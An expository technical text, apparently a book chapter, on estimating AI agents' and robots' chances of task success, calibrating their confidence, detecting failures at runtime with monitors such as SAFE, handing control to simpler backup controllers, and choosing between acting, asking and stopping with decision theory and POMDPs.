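If two steps each have a success rate of 0.9 and their successes have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855, instead of the 0.81 that independence would give. Depending on the correlation, this probability can be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.90. With more than two steps, the success rates and pairwise correlations are not enough to determine the probability that every step succeeds.

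Assuming independence therefore makes a robot too sure of a bowl's material when its readings share an error, but too pessimistic about a task when failures tend to occur together, because some attempts then contain several failures and more contain none.

A product can still be exact if each factor takes the earlier steps into account. Let λ_t be the chance that step t fails when all the steps before it have succeeded. Then

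P(success) = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_T),

whatever the dependence between steps. If λ is 2% at every step, a task of 50 steps succeeds with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. To reach 90%, the agent would need a failure chance of about 0.2% per step.

The 2% must be each step's failure rate among attempts with no earlier errors. If it were the rate over all attempts, including those that had already gone wrong, the overall success rate could be anything from 0% to 98%. The conditional rate is harder to measure for late steps because fewer error-free attempts reach them. Of 1,000 attempts with a 2% failure chance per step, only about 370 would reach the fiftieth step without an error, and about seven of those would fail there.

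### What happens in real agents

Lin and colleagues measured these effects in agents built on four language models. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 300 questions from HotpotQA by searching for articles, with at most six steps per question. Two smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, with at most 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts and Llama-3.1-8B made 416, spread over 134 games. At each step, the agent stated its confidence in its current action and estimated the chance that the whole task would succeed.

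#### Correlation between steps

ALFWorld includes a hand-written planner that can calculate how many steps remain to the goal. The researchers counted a step as correct if it did not lengthen the remaining plan. They measured how strongly a step being correct correlated with an error-free history, and compared repeated attempts at the same game so that differences in difficulty between games would not create a correlation.

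The correlation depended heavily on what counted as a correct step. For Qwen3.5-9B, it was 0.04 under the lenient definition, 0.18 if a step only had to be an action that the simulation allowed, and 0.40 if it had to bring the goal closer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.02, 0.27 and 0.27, and the 0.02 could be due to chance.

Even a weak correlation matters over a long task. With the lenient definition, multiplying Qwen3.5-9B's average step success rates predicted that 49% of attempts would be error-free after 20 steps, but 62% were. After 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%.

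Those products used measured success rates. Multiplying an agent's own confidence can give much worse estimates, because overconfidence compounds. An agent that reports 95% confidence at each of four independent steps but succeeds at each only 80% of the time would predict an 81% success rate for a task that succeeds 41% of the time. In a separate test with chains of four unrelated questions, the calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition with a measurable correlation between errors, overconfidence at the individual steps contributed about ten times as much to the calibration error as the correlation did.

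#### Stated confidence against a step count

The agents' estimates of task success beat the step-count baseline for some tasks and models but not others. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's estimate had an AUROC of 0.59 and the step count 0.56, a difference that could be due to chance. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the step count ranked attempts no better than random. The model's own estimate ranked them clearly better, but its probabilities were less accurate.

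In ALFWorld, the step count distinguished successful attempts from failed ones much better than the stated estimate did. For Qwen3.5-9B, the step count had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.53 for the stated estimate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.77 and 0.29. An AUROC of 0.29 means that the Llama model's estimates tended to be higher in attempts that failed. The step count is informative because successful attempts finish early, while failing ones continue until the step limit. Attempts at the easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and nearly always succeeded, while attempts at the hardest type took 46 and rarely succeeded.

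On HotpotQA, adding the final length of each attempt raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65, purely through hindsight.

#### Late overconfidence

The table compares the agents' stated chance of success with the actual success rate early and late in an attempt. A positive gap means overconfidence.

| Model and task | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −0.096 | +0.286 |
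| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four agents were overconfident late in their attempts, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 measurements. This is probably partly because attempts still running near the limit usually fail, and the agents don't lower their estimates enough. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 77% of the attempts it finished in three steps, but in only 13% of those that reached the sixth step.

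Pooling all the steps hides this pattern. Qwen2.5-32B's calibration error over all steps was 0.125, a modest figure that averages early underconfidence with late overconfidence. A correction fitted to the pooled data reduced this error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Engineers should therefore check the signed gap at each stage of a task, especially the late stages, where few attempts remain.

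The two kinds of confidence can also be wrong in opposite directions. In ALFWorld, both models were underconfident about their individual actions throughout, even while they were overconfident about the task as a whole. We therefore can't infer how well calibrated one kind is by checking the other.

### When an agent can repair its errors

The products above assume that a single failed step ruins the task. Microwaving the metal bowl would ruin it, but the robot can recover from picking up that bowl if it notices the weight and puts it back. Suppose the robot makes an error in 2% of steps and repairs three-quarters of those errors without adding time or risk. Only 0.5% of steps then cause a lasting failure, and a 50-step task succeeds 78% of the time instead of 36%.

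However, repairing an error rarely restores an agent's original chance of success. In ALFWorld, the first error came about a third of the way through the attempt for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way for Llama-3.1-8B, and both models' average confidence in that action was about 85%. In roughly six out of ten of these attempts, the agent later got back to a position as close to the goal as before the error. Yet only 10% of the Qwen model's attempts and 8% of the Llama model's went on to succeed, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps the agents used to reverse their errors. A formula that counted these repairs as full recoveries would have greatly overestimated the agents' chance of success.

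We can also define a step as successful if the task can still succeed after it. A repairable error is then not a failure, and the product of the step probabilities is correct by construction. But an agent usually cannot observe whether success is still possible, so estimating each factor is as hard as estimating the chance of success directly.

Risk also does not determine what the agent should do next, because two equally risky situations can differ in how much an intervention would help.

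### Uncertainty that falls when the agent asks

Methods that add or average uncertainty over a trajectory have a similar problem with information-gathering. In Oh and colleagues' general formula, the total uncertainty is the uncertainty of the initial request plus that of the agent's action and the reply it receives at each turn. The formula is correct for entropy, but a large total does not mean the task will probably fail.

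Suppose two robots are each unsure which of two bowls their owner wants heated. One asks and gets an answer, the other picks a bowl at random, and both carry on with equal confidence. Their uncertainty averaged over the task may be almost the same, but the first robot heats the right bowl and the second has a 50% chance of heating the wrong one. The average doesn't reflect that only the first robot obtained the missing information.

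The customer-service tests by Oh and colleagues, whose AUROC scores were often close to chance, show the same weakness. The researchers tracked the running average of each agent's uncertainty on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and uses a company's database. The average did not clearly separate failed conversations from successful ones. In the telecoms tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed conversations than of successful ones, so treating falling uncertainty as a sign of progress would have misled an engineer.

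Uncertainty about the customer's replies is also difficult to measure. An agent's language model can assign a probability to a customer's message, but in these tests its probabilities differed markedly from those of the model simulating the customer. High uncertainty about an action can also be harmless, as when a robot could either fetch the bowl or open the microwave first and both are good options. Oh and colleagues therefore want models of uncertainty that depend on the type of action, so that a useful answer lowers the estimated uncertainty but an irreversible commitment does not. Data for building such models are scarce, because only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks they reviewed had labels for every turn.

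### Learning the chance of success from whole attempts

Engineers can instead train a predictor on complete attempts, so the outcomes it learns from reflect repairs, correlations and time limits. This requires no labels for individual steps. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) do this for robots that run on vision-language-action models. They calculate the Brier score at every moment of an attempt against the final outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The best prediction at any moment is then the true chance of success given everything that has happened so far. In reinforcement learning, this is the value function of the robot's policy, so engineers can use established methods to estimate it.

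The simplest method trains the prediction at every step towards the final outcome. If the robot grips the bowl perfectly and then drops it by bad luck, the method labels the perfect grip a failure. Temporal-difference learning instead trains each prediction towards the next one, and only the last towards the outcome:

loss = Σ (f(h_t) − f(h_{t+1}))² + (f(h_T) − outcome)².

Here f is the predictor, h_t is the history up to step t, and the sum runs over all steps before the last step, T. During training, an older copy of the predictor computes f(h_{t+1}), so the target does not change with every update. The prediction for a good grip moves towards the predictor's estimate for the state that follows it. That estimate reflects many attempts, so a single unlucky drop affects the prediction less.

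The researchers tested both methods on four robot models, using simulated LIBERO tasks and recordings from two physical arms, a WidowX and a Franka. The table shows results on tasks that the predictor had not trained on, averaged over 21 random divisions of the tasks. In each case, the predictor used the same network and the robot model's internal state.

| Robot model and setting | Brier, final outcome | Brier, temporal difference | AUROC, final outcome | AUROC, temporal difference |
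|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.690 | 0.651 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.681 | 0.643 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.650 | 0.829 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX arm | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| π0-FAST, Franka arm | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.567 | 0.684 |

Temporal-difference learning improved the Brier score in five of the six settings, but AUROC in only three. It therefore seems to improve the accuracy of the probabilities more consistently than the ranking of attempts. The Franka recordings contain equal numbers of successes and failures for each task, so always predicting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. Training on the final outcome scored worse than this baseline, while temporal-difference learning scored better.

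The method also improved both measures in all five settings when it used only the probabilities that a robot model assigns to its own movements, which are available for all of these models except π0. On LIBERO, averaging OpenVLA's probabilities without any training gave an AUROC of about 0.48, while the trained predictor reached 0.73. Such probabilities need to be linked to task outcomes because some uncertainty doesn't matter to the task. For example, a robot may be unsure whether to open or close its empty gripper as it moves towards the bowl, but either choice may be fine.

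The results on the physical arms are easier to interpret than those in simulation because, in the physical recordings, every attempt at a given task has the same length, whether it succeeds or fails. On LIBERO, as in the VLAConf tests, elapsed time may have raised the scores, and the comparison did not include a step-count baseline.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also used the predictor to choose between possible movements, which raised OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO by 15%. The robot had to try each movement in an accurate simulator first, and such simulators exist for few real kitchens. The predictor estimates the chance of success for one policy, so engineers would have to collect new attempts and retrain the predictor after any update that changed the robot's behavior.

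## Detecting failure while the robot is running

A robot can grip a bowl correctly and drop it a second later, so an estimate made beforehand soon goes out of date. A runtime monitor watches a running system and raises an alarm when the system seems to be failing. It needs a score that rises when things go wrong and a threshold that triggers the alarm. Engineers build the score in two main ways. Some monitors learn only from successful attempts and flag departures from them, while others learn to distinguish success from failure using examples of both.

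### Monitors that learn from successes alone

Most robot policies learn by imitating demonstrations, which are nearly all successes. Examples of failure take time to collect, and failures come in many forms. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows a single policy failing in several ways at the simple task of putting a square on a peg. The policy drops the square early or late, leaves it tilted, or never picks it up.

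FAIL-Detect needs no examples of failure. Its best score, logpZO, comes from a network trained to turn camera and joint readings from successful attempts into random noise with a bell-curve distribution. Unfamiliar readings tend to produce larger outputs than familiar ones, so the score is the output's squared size. Calculating it took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for an earlier method that samples 256 possible movements and checks whether successive plans agree.

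The researchers tested several such scores on four simulated tasks and on a two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures. Random guessing would get 50%. With the best score for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robot. An engineer must choose one score in advance, so would probably get slightly lower accuracy.

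### Why novelty alone is a poor alarm

The physical tests also included unfamiliar settings, such as a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, or a green towel when the robot had trained on white and grey ones. With thresholds set in familiar conditions, most of the scores flagged most attempts, in some cases including nearly all the successful ones. Thresholds set on successes from the new setting worked better, but they require collecting those successes first. Xu and colleagues note that many of the successes in new settings were slow or jerky and may have deserved to be flagged.

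Flagging every new task is a poor way to detect failure in a robot meant to do new tasks. *SAFE*, discussed below, reports that vision-language-action models (VLAs) have a success rate of 80–90% on tasks they trained on and 30–60% on new ones. If a monitor flagged every new task, 30–60% of its alarms would interrupt attempts that were going to succeed, and it couldn't distinguish those attempts from the ones that were going to fail.

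### SAFE

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains on failures as well, and uses one detector for all tasks. The idea came from plotting the internal states of a VLA during many attempts. For some models, the states from failing attempts gathered in one region, whatever the task. When the robot dropped a pot halfway through, its internal state moved into that region. The method works as follows:

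1. Engineers run the robot on a range of tasks and label each attempt as a success or a failure. They do not need to mark when the failure began.
2. At each step, they take the hidden state from the VLA's last layer, just before the model converts it into a movement.
3. A network with two layers turns the hidden state into a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes this number up in failed attempts and down in successful ones.
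4. The failure score is the running total of these numbers. A variant uses a network with memory (an LSTM) and needs no total.
5. Engineers record the scores of successful attempts that the network did not train on. At each moment, the threshold is the average of those scores plus a margin. Conformal prediction sets the margin so that, for example, at least 95% of new successes should stay below the threshold from start to finish.

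The threshold has to rise over time because the score grows even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the network adds 0.1 to the score per step in normal operation, and the threshold stays 5 above the normal score. At step 50, when the score is 5, the robot drops the bowl, and the network starts adding 0.9 per step. The score passes the moving threshold seven steps later. A fixed threshold of 25, high enough for a normal job of 200 steps, would not trigger the alarm until 23 steps after the drop.

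The network adds less than a millisecond to each decision. Gu and colleagues tested it on three kinds of VLA in simulation, and on a physical Franka arm that attempted 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures on each. They kept some tasks out of training. The table gives the AUROC.

| Failure score | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real arm, seen tasks | Real arm, unseen tasks |
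|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, two-layer network | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.868 | 0.642 |
| SAFE, network with memory | 0.823 | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.587 |
| Nearest neighbours, by angle | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.802 | 0.595 |
| Nearest neighbours, by distance | 0.809 | 0.696 | 0.804 | 0.603 |
| Token probabilities and entropies (four scores) | 0.48–0.56 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.46–0.54 |

The nearest-neighbour scores compare the current hidden state with stored ones, and rise when the current state is closer to past failures than to past successes. They need no training and perform almost as well as SAFE. In simulation, SAFE's lead over them on unseen tasks comes mostly from one of the four benchmarks. On the two benchmarks where token scores were available, the better nearest-neighbour score did as well as SAFE, and both did far better than the token scores.

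On the real arm, SAFE's score fell from 0.868 on seen tasks to 0.642 on unseen ones. Its lead of 0.04 over the best nearest-neighbour score is smaller than the variation in scores between different choices of unseen tasks. Gu and colleagues suggest that the 13 tasks were more diverse, so their failures had less in common.

The limit on false alarms was also less reliable on new tasks. It depends on calibration attempts and later attempts coming from the same source. On three of the five benchmarks, more successful attempts crossed the threshold than the chosen false-alarm rate allowed.

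### SAFECAST

One remedy is to make the training and calibration attempts more like the situations the robot will meet. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added distracting objects to the scene, reworded the instruction, or did both, then ran the robot again. They used the resulting attempts to train SAFE's network and set its threshold.

The table compares the two methods under changed conditions. The first two columns give an area computed from a limited range of thresholds. A monitor that always raises the alarm scores 0 on this measure, so the figures are not comparable with SAFE's AUROC above. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught.

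| Robot model and setting | Area, SAFE | Area, SAFECAST | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST | F1, always alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.713 | 0.753 | 0.527 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.594 | 0.801 | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.831 |
| π0, real arm | 0.263 | 0.381 | 0.409 | 0.541 | 0.732 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.550 | 0.666 | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.765 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every comparison, although the largest gain in area, for OpenVLA, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the third row, where π0 ran on the real arm, a monitor that always raised the alarm had a much better F1 score than either method. Constant alarms score well on F1 when more than half of the attempts fail, as they did here, but a useful monitor should still score higher.

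When Rajaprakash and colleagues also added other changes, such as lighting and table texture, the detector generally did worse than with distracting objects and rewordings alone. Simulation looks promising as an easier source of data. A detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real attempts had an area of 0.410 on the real arm, compared with 0.228 for one trained and calibrated on the smaller real dataset. None of these methods restores the conformal guarantee, and the detector can still fail under a change unlike any in the added attempts.

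### Training the policy's own confidence

SAFE and SAFECAST leave the robot's policy alone and add a detector beside it. CalVLA, the fine-tuning method introduced earlier, changes the policy instead, so that its own action probabilities become the failure score. Godwin pairs a moment from a successful attempt with a moment from a failed attempt at the same task, at about the same fraction of the way through. Training then reduces

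loss = [max(0, 0.2 − confidence in the success + confidence in the failure)]².

The loss is zero once confidence in the successful attempt is at least 0.2 higher. With confidences of 0.7 and 0.6, it is 0.01.

This raised AUROC from 0.45 to 0.73, but the 95% interval for the method's advantage over a simple linear probe runs from −0.01 to 0.20, so that comparison is inconclusive. Another reason for caution is that the retrained policy did worse than three probes on the 50 validation starting arrangements, with an AUROC of 0.63 compared with 0.70 to 0.74 for the probes.

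Task success fell from 58% to an average of 55% over three training runs, which succeeded on 58, 54 and 53 of the 100 test arrangements. The fall may be due to chance, but a probe cannot lower task success at all. Labelling whole attempts may have contributed by training the policy to have low confidence in the correct movements at the start of an attempt that later failed.

### Failures that look like normal operation

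*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals that detect different kinds of failure. One works well when the robot starts to make fast, jerky movements, and the other when it keeps retrying the same grasp or falls back on a default movement. Each signal did well on some tasks, but only the combination was reliable across all of them.

A robot can also fail while moving smoothly. *Body and Soul* (2026) examined 193 failed attempts by one robot model at simulated household tasks and estimated that 43% of failures involved a wrong decision. In 24% the robot chose the wrong target, and in 19% it lost track of the order of steps or of its progress. A monitor that checks for jerky movement would miss the error if the robot steadily picked up the metal bowl and carried it to the microwave. Catching that error requires comparing what the robot is holding with what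 the owner asked for.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

An alarm is useful only if something safe can happen next. The best-known design for this is Simplex, which Lui Sha described in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) characterises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) sets out its three parts for a mobile robot:

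- A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify, normally drives the robot.
- A high-assurance controller, which is simple enough to verify, keeps the robot safe but may do the job slowly or not at all.
- A decision module watches the robot's state and the proposed actions. It switches to the second controller when an action could lead to danger, and back once the robot is safe and stable.

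The backup doesn't have to be able to do the task. A kitchen arm's backup might only stop the arm and hold it still. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, meaning that the learned controller supplies the skill but keeps control only while the monitored state justifies it.

The hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that break no rule now from states in which the robot can still avoid breaking one later. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. The robot has to switch while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and checks its state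 every 0.1 seconds. It may travel 0.1 m before the next check and another 0.1 m while braking, so it has to switch at least 0.2 m from a person's hand.

A backup controller may be unable to prevent a collision if the robot switches to it too late. The software in the Uber car in Tempe detected an emergency about a second too late for the car to stop, so even a perfect backup controller could only have reduced the speed of the collision.

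Hobbs and colleagues also describe a case in which control switched in time from the unverified controller, here a human pilot, to an automatic system. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turning F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

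Later work loosens some of the original requirements. In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds rules for switching back and retrains the neural controller after it proposes something unsafe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. If engineers can certify the backup only for a small region, the robot has to switch early and often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) enlarges that region by choosing among several backups according to the situation.

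Simplex only partly suits a kitchen robot. Engineers can calculate when an arm must stop from measured distance and speed, but they have no such formula for recognizing that a bowl is probably the wrong one. If the vision model labels a metal bowl as plastic, a decision module that relies on that label will not detect the danger. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that systems built on foundation models typically lack certified operating regions and verified fallbacks with specified switching conditions. A score like SAFE's can trigger a switch to the backup, but it estimates whether the task will fail, not whether the backup can still prevent harm.

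### How late are the alarms?

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how long a monitor has to raise a useful alarm. They saved the complete state of a simulated robot every few steps. After a failed attempt, they ran the robot repeatedly from each saved state, either letting it continue or first making it freeze, release its grip where appropriate and draw back. The deadline for the alarm is the last state from which, by a cautious estimate, the robot would probably have succeeded.

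For OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 of 66 failures had a saved state from which simply continuing would probably have worked. In those 14, the deadline was typically step 44 of 220. With the scripted recovery, 33 failures had such a state, and the typical deadline moved to step 64. A simple monitor that raised an alarm when the gripper stopped making progress caught 88% of failures, but it caught them at step 133 on average.

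Whether an alarm is late therefore depends on the response as well as the monitor. The deadlines were so early that an alarm at a random moment would have missed about 73% of them, so a late alarm does not by itself prove that the monitor is bad. In 32 of the 66 failures, neither response would have helped at any point.

### What an assessor should check

#### False alarms per hour

Researchers usually report false alarms as a share of successful attempts, but a low percentage can still mean frequent interruptions. If a kitchen robot does 30 successful jobs an hour and its monitor interrupts 5% of them, the owner gets 12 false alarms in an eight-hour day.

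When failures are rare, even a detector with a high AUROC can raise more false alarms than real ones. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.977 on 2,772 attempts, of which 135 failed. At a strict threshold, it caught 80% of failures and flagged 2.0% of successes, giving about 108 real alarms and 53 false ones. At a looser threshold, it caught 96% of failures and flagged 6.1% of successes, giving about 130 real alarms and 161 false ones.

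Small tests leave the false-alarm rate uncertain. *OGAM* (2026), which monitors the objects a robot model attends to, stopped 3 of OpenVLA's 63 successful attempts (4.8%), but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%.

#### Warning time

An assessor should measure the time from the alarm to the last moment when the planned response would still work. Many studies instead measure from the moment a person would have stepped in, which is hard to identify when a robot freezes or repeatedly fails to grasp an object.

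Very early alarms need scrutiny as well. In one of its tests, SAFE predicted 40% of the failures after the first step, when the robot had barely moved. It was probably recognising difficult starting arrangements, which is useful before a job but is different from detecting that something is going wrong. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) found that 29–38% of one monitor's alarms on two simulated suites came before the failure had begun, compared with 7–21% for another. Such alarms may be based on real signs of a coming failure or may be lucky guesses, and the false-alarm rate helps to distinguish the two.

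#### Unseen tasks

The test should hold out whole tasks, because SAFE's results on the real arm depended heavily on whether it had trained on the task. The test should also cover the threshold as well as the score. In the *RESCUE* experiments, a detector built like SAFE had its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate on held-out tasks was 26.5%.

Evaluations also have to control for elapsed time. Every failure in those experiments ran until time was up, so a score that only counted steps had an AUROC of 1.0. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues looked only at an early part of each attempt, the AUROC of the progress monitor fell from 0.979 to 0.637. Gu and colleagues avoided the problem in simulation by cutting every attempt at a task to the length of the shortest.

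#### Whether intervening improved the outcome

A good failure predictor can still make a robot perform worse. *Body and Soul* cites work by Soddy and colleagues, who predicted a robot model's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably raised its success rate.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate when stopping and starting again is worthwhile. In simplified form, the highest false-alarm rate a monitor can afford is

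p / (1 − p) × share of failures caught × cost saved per caught failure / cost of a false alarm,

where p is the share of attempts that fail. For OpenVLA-OFT, p was 13.7% and the progress monitor caught 87.9% of failures. Each catch saved 87 steps, worth 0.09 of a reset, while each false alarm cost 1.24 resets, because the robot had to start a job again that it would have finished. The affordable rate comes to 1.0%, and the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that caught every failure at once could have afforded only 2.0–3.3%, depending on the robot model and the timing of false alarms.

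On the two stronger robot policies, no tested monitor clearly did better than never intervening. On deliberately weakened policies, which failed more often, the SAFE-style detector saved money in three of six tests. Using the scripted recovery instead of a full restart also cut losses by a factor of 3 to 13.

These figures include only time and resets, and the simulated failures caused no damage. If each failure also did damage equivalent to five resets, and every caught failure was caught in time to prevent it, the same formula shows that the progress monitor would be worth using up to a false-alarm rate of about 35%. A monitor that isn't worth using when a robot might drop a towel may be well worth using when it might microwave a metal bowl, provided that the alarm comes before the microwave starts.

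## Choosing between acting, gathering information, asking and stopping

When a monitor raises an alarm, or an instruction could refer to either of two bowls, the robot can carry on, look again, ask its owner or stop. The best choice depends on how likely the robot is to be wrong and on the drawbacks of each option.

### The threshold for a single decision

Suppose a robot is holding a bowl that may be metal, and it can either heat the bowl or ask the owner first. Heating a metal bowl carries a penalty of 100, and interrupting the owner carries a penalty of 5. If the owner always answers correctly, the total penalty for asking is 5. The average penalty for heating without asking is 100 × p, where p is the chance that the bowl is metal. The robot should therefore heat the bowl without asking only when p is below 5%.

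The robot can compare stopping with its other options in the same way. If nobody is at home and leaving the food cold has a loss of 20, the robot should heat the bowl when p is below 20% and stop otherwise.

Lin and colleagues trace this approach to Chow's 1970 rule, under which a threshold on a calibrated risk score is optimal for a single decision. Calibration is essential because a robot that estimates a 3% risk when the true rate is 10% will go ahead with an average loss of 10, when asking would have limited the loss to 5.

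### What a second look is worth

The robot may also be able to inspect the bowl before deciding. Let the chance that it is metal be 30%, the cost of a look be 1, and the sensor be right 98% of the time for either material. Without looking, the robot should ask, at a cost of 5. If it looks first, there are two possible readings:

- "Plastic" has a probability of 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 69.2%. The chance that the bowl is metal is then only 0.9%, so the robot heats it. The sensor misses a metal bowl in 0.6% of all jobs, which adds 0.006 × 100 = 0.60 to the average cost.
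- "Metal" has a probability of 30.8%. The robot then asks, which adds 0.308 × 5 = 1.54.

Looking adds a loss of 1, which brings the total to 1 + 0.60 + 1.54 = 3.14. This is less than the loss of 5 without looking, so the robot should look first. The value of information is the reduction in loss before counting the look itself, here 5 − 2.14 = 2.86. A look is worth taking if it adds a loss of less than 2.86.

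| Sensor accuracy | Chance of metal after a "plastic" reading | Average cost of looking first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2.50 | Look |
| 98% | 0.9% | 3.14 | Look |
| 90% | 4.5% | 5.70 | Ask at once |
| 80% | 9.7% | 6.00 | Ask at once |

The sensor has to be correct about 92% of the time to justify looking. At 80%, the information has no value because the robot would ask regardless of the reading.

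### Planning several steps ahead

In the table, the robot can look only once. If it can look twice and the errors are independent, the 90% sensor becomes worth using. If the first reading is "metal", the robot asks. If it is "plastic", the robot looks again, heats the bowl if the second reading is also "plastic", and asks otherwise. The average cost is 1 for the first look, 0.66 for the second, 0.30 for heating metal bowls that were read as plastic twice, and 2.15 for asking. The total is 4.11, which is less than the 5 for asking at once. If glare made the second reading repeat the first, the same plan would cost 6.36.

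A robot that considers only one look ahead would miss this plan. The standard framework for finding such plans is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, defines it by six parts:

- the possible states, such as a plastic or a metal bowl in the gripper
- the actions, such as heating, looking and asking
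- the observations, such as a reading of "plastic"
- a transition function, which gives the probability that an action changes one state into another
- an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation after an action
- a reward function, in which costs count as negative rewards

The robot can't observe the state directly, so it chooses actions from its belief state. A policy assigns an action to every belief. The best policy satisfies

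V(b) = max over a of [ R(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ].

Here V(b) is the value of belief b, R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward for action a, and the sum runs over the possible observations o. The updated belief is b′, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Looking earns no reward in itself, but it has value because it can lead to beliefs from which the robot acts better, so the equation needs no separate rule for gathering information.

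#### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Solving POMDPs exactly is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. No known algorithm solves all POMDPs both exactly and quickly.

Part of the difficulty is the number of states. If each of ten bowls may be plastic, metal or ceramic, there are 59,049 combinations, and a belief must include a probability for each. The other part is the number of possible futures. *No Compromise in Solution Quality* (2023) explains that a planner has to consider future actions interleaved with the observations that might follow them. With three actions and two observations per step, there are about 60 million possible sequences over ten steps.

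Kurniawati recalls that most benchmark problems once had fewer than 30 states, and that the best algorithms still took many hours to solve them. The breakthrough was to plan only for a sample of the beliefs that the robot could reach from its starting point. Point-based value iteration was the first such method to work well on hundreds of states. For each stored belief, it simulates one step of every action and keeps the resulting belief that differs most from those already stored. It found a good policy for a chasing game with 870 states, although this took about 50 hours.

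#### How online planners approximate the answer

An offline planner computes a whole policy in advance. An online planner works out only the next action, then plans again. A common version works like this:

1. Draw a possible state from the current belief, for example one in which the bowl is metal.
2. Simulate a sequence of actions and observations from that state, and record the total cost.
3. Repeat many times, spending more simulations on the actions that have done best so far.
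4. When time runs out, take the first action with the best average.
5. Update the belief with the real observation and start again.

The robot can stop such a planner at any time and use its best answer so far. Continuous observations such as camera images remain difficult because two simulations almost never produce the same one. *An On-Line POMDP Solver for Continuous Observation Spaces* (Hoerger and Kurniawati, 2020) reports that most online planners therefore group observations into categories or limit how many they consider. The paper's own planner avoids both by combining tree search with a particle filter. Long tasks are another active problem, which *Think Fast and Far* (2026) addresses by sampling states rapidly.

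Sampling can also miss rare events. If an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a fire, a planner that runs 1,000 independent simulations of it has a 37% chance of never simulating a fire.

### When an average hides a rare disaster

A planner that minimises average cost can choose a dangerous action even if it plans perfectly. The table compares three ways to heat a meal, using invented costs.

| Plan | Possible costs | Average cost | Chance of losing 100 or more | Average of the worst 1% |
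|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then heat | Always 5 | 5.00 | 0% | 5 |
| Use the microwave without asking | Usually 1, but 3,000 for a fire (0.1%) | 4.00 | 0.1% | 301 |
| Use the oven without asking | Usually 1, but 100 for a cracked bowl (2%) | 2.98 | 2% | 100 |

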